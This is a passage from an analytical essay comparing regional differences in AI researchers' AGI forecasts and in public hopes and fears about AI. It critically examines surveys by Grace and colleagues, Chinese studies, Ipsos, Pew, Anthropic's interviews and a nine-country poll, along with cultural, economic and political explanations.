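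The next survey to report a regional difference was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at one or more of six leading venues. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

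The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are not directly comparable, because the first is between Asia and North America, the region with the latest dates, and the second is between Asia and all other regions combined. The 2016 regression implies a European forecast of about 50 years. Combining that with the North American forecast and the few from elsewhere suggests that Asian researchers' forecasts were perhaps 25 to 30 years earlier than everyone else's in 2016.

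Everyone's forecasts had also become shorter, from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. If each region had cut its forecast by the same proportion, a gap of 25 to 30 years would have shrunk to about 15 without any region changing its view relative to the others. This calculation is rough, and the difference between 15 and 11 years is too small to support a firm conclusion, so the regions may have converged a little or not at all.

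In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI around 2046 and North Americans expected it around 2090. By 2023, the combined forecast for all regions was 2047, close to the Asian respondents' earlier date. This shift fits the evidence-driven hypothesis, because the combined date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years over a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. It doesn't prove that the Asian respondents knew something others didn't, since whichever group gives the earliest dates will look accurate when a technology speeds up.

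The 11-year gap is also smaller than the effect of how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents probabilities and asked for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A perfectly consistent person would express the same beliefs either way, but respondents put the 50% point 17 years away when asked for years and 34 years away when asked for probabilities.

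Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the wording is unlikely to have created the regional gap. But such a large difference between versions suggests that many researchers don't have a date in mind before they are asked, and work one out from whatever information the question gives them. Some of the regional difference could come from how people settle on a number. In 2016, wording mattered less than region. In the regression, wording changed forecasts by a factor of about 1.4, while the difference between North America and Asia was a factor of 2.9.

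### Hope and fear by region

Dates only show how soon people expect the technology. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These were the median answers in 2023:

| Effect on humanity | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 25% | 25% |
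| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers educated in Asia were somewhat more hopeful than others, though they gave the worst outcome the same chance. When asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, they gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans.

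I wouldn't conclude from this that Asian-educated researchers are twice as afraid. People tend to give round numbers when asked for small probabilities, and if many of them choose 5% or 10%, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. The regions were also level on the "extremely bad" outcome. But there is no sign that the Asian-educated researchers were less worried about extinction, as we would expect if such fear were Western.

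On this evidence, the claim that enthusiasm about AGI is more common in the West is wrong about AI researchers. Those educated in Asia gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence, a higher chance of an extremely good outcome, and at least as high a chance of catastrophe. The enthusiasm could still have originated in Silicon Valley, because these researchers publish in English at international conferences and could easily have learned to think about such machines from American colleagues or books. They are also probably the Asian researchers most exposed to Silicon Valley's ideas, so colleagues who publish only in Chinese or Japanese might answer differently.

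In 2023, the median researcher surveyed saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI arriving, and a 60% chance within 30 years. These estimates had hardly changed since 2016. The typical AI researcher evidently takes superintelligence seriously but doubts that it will arrive suddenly after HLMI.

A critic could object that the surveys are Californian, since Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, is in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a Californian foundation, paid for the 2023 survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that asking for a probability of extinction treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. I think this is partly right, because someone who has never worried about extinction will still enter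 a number, and 5% is an easy one to choose. But the objection explains the regional pattern less well, since everyone was asked the same question. If the idea were foreign to Asian researchers, one might expect more of them to answer zero.

### Region compared with exposure to the arguments

Researchers' expectations may depend on whether they have encountered the arguments, regardless of where they are from. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. That four-point difference is about the same size as the regional one.

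People who had thought more about the subject also gave a higher chance to an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10% among those who had thought less. More thought was therefore associated with both more hope and more fear, the combination that technophilosophical enthusiasm refers to. It is unclear whether thinking about the subject leads to these views or the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about it.

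Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about 10% of those contacted, and asked whether they knew various terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

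Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. The data are consistent with this but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge, England. They know the terms and worry about the risks because of their work, and they could be producing a good part of the correlation by themselves.

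Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology (including an extract from *Situational Awareness*) or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, so a few minutes' reading apparently doesn't change many professionals' minds. The newcomers at the Harvard book talk changed their opinions more after an hour, though they had chosen to attend.

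People in communities that have discussed these arguments for years differ from AI researchers in general much more than researchers from different regions differ from each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described a set of volunteers who had forecast AI's progress in 2025, and whose views it considered fairly common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, about 17 years before the date in the 2023 researcher survey. Three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of the researchers gave them at least 10%. Some of the difference exists because people who already expect AGI soon join such communities, but it still supports the earlier conclusion that the outlook belongs to a community more than to the West.

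### Two surveys in China

Everyone in Grace's surveys answered in English. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) offers a useful check because it reports a survey of 1,032 people in China, conducted between May and July 2021. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI and its ethics. The survey used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. Fewer than a third of the respondents worked in AI, and the rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other jobs.

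More than 76% of the AI professionals thought strong AI was achievable. Across the whole sample, 77% thought people should develop it and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk. Many respondents must therefore have held both views, a combination also familiar in San Francisco. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so respondents weren't reacting to the excitement that followed.

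The 63 respondents who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies were, if anything, slightly more convinced. Among them, 81% thought strong AI achievable, 79% wanted it, and 72% saw an existential risk. Most of the benefits they mentioned were practical, such as higher productivity and help with natural disasters, but they also included "promoting humans to face the future and explore the universe". But fewer than 5% thought autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030, and 21% thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly by then.

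Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign researchers do, which contradicts Grace's results. Their evidence is poor. They found that about 88% of AI professionals chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, and compared this with a foreign survey that put the 90% mark at about 2109. But the 88% includes everyone who chose any date, and the most popular date in the whole sample was 2050. Later writers have wrongly taken the figure to mean that most Chinese experts expect to wait a century.

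A survey of Chinese students makes a good comparison, although it contains one of those misreadings. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. Half expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day. Only 17% agreed that it could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed.

The gap between Corvino and Li's 17% and Zeng and Sun's 68% is far larger than any regional difference in Grace's surveys, though both figures come from educated people in China. The gap is partly due to the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about the danger from strong AI, so someone who thought it would never exist could still call it dangerous. Corvino and Li asked how worried people were that AI might eventually become a threat, which depends on how likely they think powerful AI is. Recruitment probably matters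 too. Zeng and Sun's team spread their survey partly through their own WeChat contacts, and friends of AI ethics researchers may be unusually interested in AI's dangers. Corvino and Li used student-only message boards and paid people to take part, so they probably reached more people with no special interest in AI.

Zeng and Sun's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how common the fear is among Chinese scientists, but better evidence that some respected researchers surveyed by a Chinese team already had it in 2021.

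### Surveys since 2023

The regional results are getting old for a field that moves this fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of methods for predicting AGI, still took its main date for when AI researchers expect AGI from the 2023 survey. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to reply to such surveys. If that tendency is stronger in some regions than in others, it could make the surveys show a regional gap that doesn't exist.

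In the largest newer survey, O'Donovan and colleagues questioned 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Unlike Grace, they asked where people worked. Of those who answered, 25% were in the United States, 11% in Britain, 8% in China and the rest in 89 other countries. They compared researchers' worries by gender, type of employer and attitude to AGI rather than by region, but they did check whether researchers in Britain differed from the others on the main issues and found no substantial differences. The same check would be possible for the roughly 300 respondents in China, although the survey was in English only.

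In the survey's early results, 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025). The question set no date, so agreeing did not mean expecting AGI soon. In a separate survey of 475 members of an international AI association, cited by O’Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026.

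When O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, which some people would count as the same fear. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues take this to mean that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. The answers are good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't dominate the profession, but they don't contradict Grace's numbers, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misinformation as their biggest worry.

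## What the public in different countries hopes and fears

AI researchers educated in Asia were, if anything, more enthusiastic about advanced AI than their Western colleagues. Polls of the general public also find more enthusiasm in much of Asia, but they mostly ask about AI products and hardly ever about AGI.

### Excitement and nervousness

Every year since 2022, the market research company Ipsos has asked people in dozens of countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, nervous. In 2026, an average of 51% across 32 countries were excited and 50% were nervous. Ipsos notes that these are often the same people. Adults under 35 were the most likely to feel either emotion, with 56% excited and 52% nervous, according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

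People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Britain is an example of a nervous country, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) compares it with the average:

| Answer in 2026 | Britain | 32-country average |
|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 62% | 50% |
| AI products excite me | 29% | 51% |
| AI products have profoundly changed my daily life | 35% | 54% |
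| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 37% | 47% |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 38% | 55% |
| AI is likely to replace me in my job within five years | 22% | 35% |

The last row is surprising because Britons are unusually nervous about AI but unusually confident that they will keep their own jobs. But 56% expect AI to make the job market worse, and only 14% expect AI to improve it. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries.

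People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI in 2025, and fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous about it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. More than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% expected it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Other Asian countries fit this pattern less well. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year while excitement rose by only two, and Japanese respondents tend not to agree with either hopeful or fearful statements about AI.

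Worldwide, 39% of respondents were nervous about AI products in 2022 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos found that attitudes changed most between the 2022 and 2023 polls, when ChatGPT was released, and have changed little since. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so feelings about AI products evidently don't rise and fall with what the best systems can do.

Attitudes to AI did improve in some countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. The British gain may not have lasted, since the share there was 38% in 2026, down from 46% in 2023, and excitement had fallen by eight points in one year.

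### Why Pew's ranking looks different

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports less enthusiasm than the Ipsos poll. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 42% were equally excited and concerned and only 16% were more excited, according to New Space Economy (2026). The more excited group did not exceed 30% or outnumber both of the other groups in any country, as Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports. Excitement is common in the Ipsos poll partly because respondents could say they were excited without saying whether their excitement outweighed their worries.

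In Pew's survey, 50% of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 48% in Brazil, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Americans are near the worried end in both Pew's and Ipsos's polls. Brazilians and Italians are among the most concerned in Pew's but less nervous than average in Ipsos's. Whether Latin Americans seem to welcome AI therefore depends quite heavily on the poll.

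Pew and Ipsos also surveyed different groups of people. Pew drew nationally representative samples and interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Ipsos relies mainly on online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. This difference may matter little in a rich country, and it is unlikely to explain the gap in Italy, where Pew interviewed people by phone. But only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 53% of Japanese and 47% of Americans. Indians who join online panels have probably heard much more about AI than most other Indians.

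Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, which reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries that Google and Ipsos ran in July 2019. The Indian respondents were 70% male, with an average age of 30, while the Americans were 49% male and averaged 44. The researchers warn that online panels in developing countries lean towards city dwellers, and that respondents on Indian panels are known in the industry for giving answers they think will please. Statistical weighting can correct for having too many young men, but it can't supply the opinions of people who never go online.

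A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of employees in 47 countries shows how large the distortion might be. More than 80% of respondents in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Yet data on whole populations, which Stanford HAI discusses in the same report, show more AI use in richer countries. The differences between countries remained after the Melbourne team controlled for age and education, but Nigerian graduates who answer online surveys may still differ greatly from those who don't.

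Sampling methods sometimes differ within one poll. For *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos questioned Americans through a standing panel called KnowledgePanel. In the other 20 countries, it used a mix of panels and "river sampling" (recruiting people as they browse the web). The different methods could partly explain any difference between Americans' answers and everyone else's.

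### Habits of agreeing and changing lists of countries

In some countries people are readier to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Stanford HAI compared eight of Ipsos' statements, and found that agreement was very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan. Suppose that this habit adds the same number of points, *a*, to both of Ipsos' main questions, while *E* and *N* are the shares who really are excited and nervous:

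excited = *E* + *a*

nervous = *N* + *a*

Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes *a*. Britain then scores 29 − 62 = −33, and the 32-country average is +1. China and Indonesia score above zero in 2025 because their excitement was the highest and fewer than half of their respondents were nervous. People who agreed with everything would also have agreed that AI made them nervous, so a habit of saying yes can't fully explain Chinese and Indonesian enthusiasm.

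The correction needs a pair of opposed statements. The Ipsos statement closest to technophilosophical enthusiasm is that AI will profoundly change people's lives, but Ipsos doesn't also ask whether life will go on much as before. The figures of over 80% in China and Southeast Asia may therefore be somewhat inflated.

Trends have a problem of their own, because the list of countries changes. Ipsos covered 30 in 2025 and 32 in 2026, and the worldwide share of nervous people fell from 52% to 50%. Imagine that it had kept the same 30 and added two where only 20% were nervous. Counting each country equally, the new average would be

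(30 × 52 + 2 × 20) / 32 = 50

without anyone having changed their mind. The rise from 39% in 2022 is too big for a few new countries to explain, but a movement of two points from one year to the next means very little.

Pew, the 2019 Google survey and the 21-country survey all left out China. Ipsos supplied Stanford HAI with Chinese figures for 2025, which Stanford HAI notes may not appear in Ipsos' own reports. The University of Melbourne surveyed Chinese employees online. None of these sources can therefore show what older people in rural China think about AI.

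### Anthropic's interviews

The largest study outside conventional polling is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked a fixed list of questions and wrote its own follow-ups based on the answers. Claude also did most of the analysis. It sorted each person's main hope into one category, marked every worry that came up, and rated their overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7.

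Some 67% of interviewees scored 5 or more, which Anthropic counts as positive, and the figure was at least 60% in every country. These were the rates of negative sentiment in some of the regions:

| Region | Interviews (approx.) | Negative about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% |
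| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% |

"Negative" seems to include neutral interviews, since the worldwide figures of 33% negative and 67% positive add up to 100%. East Asians and North Americans were equally negative, which does not fit easily with a simple contrast between an enthusiastic East and a gloomy West. But Anthropic did not offer Claude in mainland China, so "East Asia" here probably means mostly Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

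All of these people had chosen to use Claude, and people who hate AI are unlikely to have an account. Selection could also affect the ranking of regions, because in places where few people use Claude, those who do may be especially keen on new technology. Anthropic mentions this as a possible reason for the warmer feelings in poorer countries. The interviewer asked about hopes before worries, which may have put people in a positive mood. Claude also may not judge tone equally well in every language, so a polite complaint in Japanese and a blunt one in English might get different scores even if they express the same feeling.

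The worries are more informative than the overall scores. Unreliable answers came first, with 27%, followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). These three were near the top almost everywhere, but others varied:

| Worry | All interviews | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak governance of AI | 15% | 18% in North America, 12% in East Asia |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13% | 17% in Western Europe, 7% in East Asia |
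| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16% | 18% in East Asia |
| Loss of meaning and creativity | 12% | 13% in East Asia |

Anthropic's summary is that people in the West worry about who controls AI, while people in East Asia worry about what using it does to people. The first claim is better supported than the second. East Asians mentioned surveillance about half as often as interviewees overall, but they mentioned lost skills and lost meaning only one or two percentage points more often. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no worries about AI, compared with 8% in North America.

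The hopes were mostly personal. The most common was to do better work (19%), and only 9% mainly wanted AI to transform society, usually by curing diseases or improving education. People in Africa, South Asia and Latin America were especially likely to hope to start a business. East Asians were the most likely to want personal growth (19%) or financial independence (15%), and some Koreans connected money with caring for their parents. North Americans were more likely than most to want help running their lives.

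Existential risk came up in only 6.7% of interviews, although people mentioned 2.3 worries on average. It was the least common of the 13 worries that Anthropic lists in full, and people in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia mentioned it less than people elsewhere. The questions partly explain the low figure. Claude asked what AI would do "for you" if you could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision. Someone who had just wished for help with email was likely to think next about AI handling email unreliably. When YouGov gave Americans a list of possible harms, at least a quarter worried about AI going rogue. Many people who would choose that worry from a list apparently don't think of it unprompted, even if they use AI regularly.

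### What the public thinks about superintelligence

Researchers have seldom asked the public about AGI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found, to their surprise, that AGI was "almost absent" from the surveys and experiments. Far more of the studies covered the United States (28%) than China (8%).

Most polls about banning superintelligence come from the United States. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of survey questions, listed five on this subject as of August 2025, all from one organisation and one country. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for a prohibition, later found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's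 president, Max Tegmark, says in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who didn't choose the present lack of regulation as an opponent. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that Americans rated human replacement and extinction highest among reasons not to develop advanced AI. That is evidence that the fear makes sense to Americans outside Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show whether it makes as much sense to people in other countries.

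A better comparison comes from a nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which was mainly about military AI. Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet users in each place between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four general statements about AI's risks. One was that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity", and the others concerned mass unemployment, losing control over our lives, and parties manipulating voters. The table shows the results for all four, and its last column gives agreement with a hopeful statement, that AI will help humanity to address existential threats.

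| Country | AI could be an existential threat | Average of the other three risks | AI will help with existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.37 | 4.12 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.33 | 4.24 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.22 | 4.44 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.92 | 4.13 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.26 | 4.73 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.07 | 5.03 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 4.88 | 4.15 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.47 | 5.14 |
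| Italy | 4.85 | 5.04 | 4.50 |

The average response in every country was on the agreeing side of the midpoint of 4. The American average was 0.7 points above the Chinese one, a gap too large to be due to chance. But opinion varied much more within China, where the standard deviation was 1.67, so two Chinese respondents picked at random would typically have differed by more than 0.7 points. Italians were about as unworried as the Chinese, and Taiwan's average was close to Spain's, so the countries don't divide neatly into a fearful West and a calm East.

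Chinese respondents rated all the risks lower. Comparing the existential threat with the other worries within each country partly corrects for this general tendency. The existential threat scored 0.42 points above the average of the other three worries in China and 0.37 points above it in the United States. Relative to their other worries about AI, Chinese respondents therefore took the danger to humanity at least as seriously as Americans did. The comparison is imperfect because a question about parties manipulating voters makes less sense in a one-party state.

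Translation could account for some of the differences between countries. Ipsos translated the questions from German into English, and from English into the other languages. The German statement is that uncontrolled AI *will* be an existential threat, whereas the other versions use *could*. The stronger wording is harder to agree with, so Germans may be more worried than their average suggests. English speakers also use "existential threat" loosely, for example to describe a supermarket that could put a corner shop out of business. The Chinese and Italian versions refer more plainly to threats to human survival, and those two countries have the lowest averages.

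Taiwan's version is almost the same sentence as China's, in traditional characters, and also refers to survival, but Taiwan's average was 0.44 points higher. Translation therefore can't explain why China's was so low. Chinese respondents may have been more careful about criticising a technology that their government promotes. They gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. The high Chinese rating could reflect similar caution, or it could be sincere.

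The statement describes what might happen if nobody controlled AI, so someone who trusts the authorities to control it can agree without being worried. A respondent could also agree without expecting superintelligence, because they might have been thinking of autonomous weapons.

### Why product optimism is a poor substitute

Few survey questions address AGI directly, and feelings about AI products don't work as a guide to belief in it, as the nine-country survey shows. Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether AI would bring benefits such as economic growth and better government planning. Across the nine countries, the correlation between average ratings of AI's benefits and of the existential threat is about −0.4. Without China it is about −0.1, which is close to no relationship. France and Germany had the same average for benefits, 4.25, but were 0.62 points apart on the threat, though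 the German wording may explain part of that. People in Taiwan were far more hopeful about benefits than people in Finland (5.00 against 4.11), and nearly as worried about the threat.

Believers in AGI are also not alone in expecting AI to have a large effect. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports on a poll by the London consultancy Public First, which covered 15 countries but not China. More than 90% of respondents believed that AI would transform the world. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). That shows serious concern, but people could have been thinking of their jobs rather than AGI.

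The hopeful statement in the nine-country survey, that AI would help humanity with existential threats, is closer to technophilosophical enthusiasm than anything in the product polls, because it concerns humanity's survival. Average agreement was highest in China, followed by Taiwan. China was also the only one of the nine where people agreed more strongly with this statement than with the statement that AI could become an existential threat.

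## Why countries differ

Writers have attributed Chinese optimism about AI, and the warmer feelings about it in much of Asia, to culture, economic growth, politics and memories of past upheavals. If these explanations are right, they should also hold in other countries, so they can be checked there. Nearly all the evidence is about AI products or AI in general, so even a good explanation of it might reveal little about who expects superintelligence.

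### Independent and interdependent selves

Cultural psychologists distinguish two ways people see themselves. In the independent model, common among European Americans, people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to change those surroundings to suit their inner goals. In the interdependent model, common in East Asia, people see themselves as connected to other people and things, and adjust to what the situation demands. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) predicted that the independent model would make people want to control AI, while the interdependent model would make them want to feel connected to it.

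In a pilot study, people chose between pictures of a person and an environment influencing each other. Chinese participants wanted the environment to have more influence than either European Americans or African Americans did. In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people read about an imaginary AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered animals, and described their ideal version of it.

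| Answer | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Ideal AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Ideal AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |

The Chinese participants were younger, and 70% of them were men, but the differences remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. The Chinese average for control was still above the middle of the scale, so the study doesn't show that Chinese people are indifferent to controlling AI. The African American participants' answers also show that culture can differ among people of the same nationality.

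The pilot and the main study used different people, and the main study didn't ask participants how they saw themselves. The research therefore can't show that people who see themselves as interdependent want a different kind of AI from people in the same country who see themselves as independent, a link that is central to its theory.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100:

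| Rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall value | 19.7 | −11.9 |

The difference in likelihood could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences probably aren't. The German and Chinese participants scored almost the same on a standard questionnaire about positive attitudes to AI, though, so whether a gap appears depends on the questions asked. The researchers recruited participants through friends, colleagues and relatives, and only about a dozen people per country rated each statement. Germans, for example, thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, and Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as one of the riskier prospects. Those answers don't fit the stereotypes, but they come from too few people to refute them.

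In a larger study, *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 601 people to rate the acceptability of three traffic camera systems from 1 to 7. The systems were cameras that human operators watch, cameras whose footage AI analyses, and AI cameras that also put offenders' faces and names on roadside screens.

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
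| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Chinese respondents were more accepting of cameras than other respondents only when the system used AI. If they simply tolerated surveillance, or agreed with whatever the survey said, they should have been keener on ordinary cameras too. Wang and colleagues suggest that decades of ordinary cameras have made opinions of them similar everywhere, and that people in China are more used to AI in payments and policing. They didn't test this explanation, and they recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on. If they are right, the gap should narrow as AI cameras spread, which would be surprising if the gap came from a deep difference in how people see themselves.

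Japan is a problem for the cultural explanation. Psychologists usually class the Japanese as interdependent, like the Chinese, yet few Japanese people express much hope about AI in the Ipsos polls.

### Rising living standards

People who have seen technology make them richer have reason to expect it to keep doing so. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* points out that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. Many Chinese people went from cash to paying by phone without ever having a bank card. In The Ideas Letter's *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists*, the technology analyst Selina Xu describes successful Chinese entrepreneurs who remember eating meat only once a year.

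This explanation predicts that people who think well of science will also think well of AI. Flanders and Nungsari found that optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI across their 24 countries, and one of the leading predictors in each. This is only modest support for the explanation because the two attitudes are so similar, and it doesn't show that growing richer caused either.

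If this explanation is right, enthusiasm should also be higher in countries whose economies have recently grown quickly. Emerging economies are more accepting of AI on average. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fit this pattern less well, because they are already rich, yet employees there use AI at work about as widely as employees in India and Nigeria. None of these studies measured how much respondents' own living standards had risen, which would test the explanation more directly.

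Growth may matter because it makes people less afraid for their jobs, but Britain is a counterexample. People there are less likely than average to expect AI to take their jobs, but more nervous about AI. In China, according to Asterisk, 95% of people in one survey were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs.

Economic interests may explain more of the differences within countries than between them. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analysed public reactions to ChatGPT in 117 countries. People were less likely to react positively if their occupations required more writing, and more likely to if their occupations required more mathematics. The effects were small. One extra point on the scale of writing skill lowered the odds of a positive rather than a neutral reaction by about 10%.

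Fear for jobs could also be arriving later in China. Xu thinks the country is about a year behind the United States in AI and in hype about it. She leaves open whether the mood would last through more large layoffs in the technology industry, though she expects the government would limit them. Taxi drivers in Wuhan were already protesting against robotaxis in 2024.

### Government and the news

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared average attitudes in the 47 countries of the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey with a 0-to-10 democracy index. People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI. After controls for income per head, age, sex, education and AI literacy, a country five points higher on the index scored about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale of acceptance.

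That difference is small, but it remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. It also remained when they controlled for individualism, which counts against the idea that democracy is only a stand-in for individualist culture. The association with trust in AI, rather than acceptance of it, was too weak to rule out chance once they included all the controls.

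Taking democracy into account also shrank the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35–40%. Rich countries tend to be democracies, so it is hard to separate the effects of wealth and democracy, especially with 11 variables and only 47 countries. Democracy alone accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance between countries, and adding AI literacy brought this to 88%. But respondents rated their own knowledge of AI, and the survey used online panels, which in poorer countries tend to miss the people who know least about it. Some of the apparent difference between countries may therefore come from who answered the survey.

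Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained official decisions mind unexplained decisions by machines less, but their data can't test this. Trust in government might matter instead, but it could work in either direction. Flanders and Nungsari describe a "stewardship pathway", in which people welcome AI because they trust their institutions to manage it, and a "substitution pathway", in which people welcome it because they would rather deal with a machine than with a corrupt official. If both happen, either high or low trust can produce enthusiasm, and we can't tell which did from a national average. Trust also depends on which government people are asked about. Pew Research Center found that people across 25 countries were more likely to trust their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than the United States or China.

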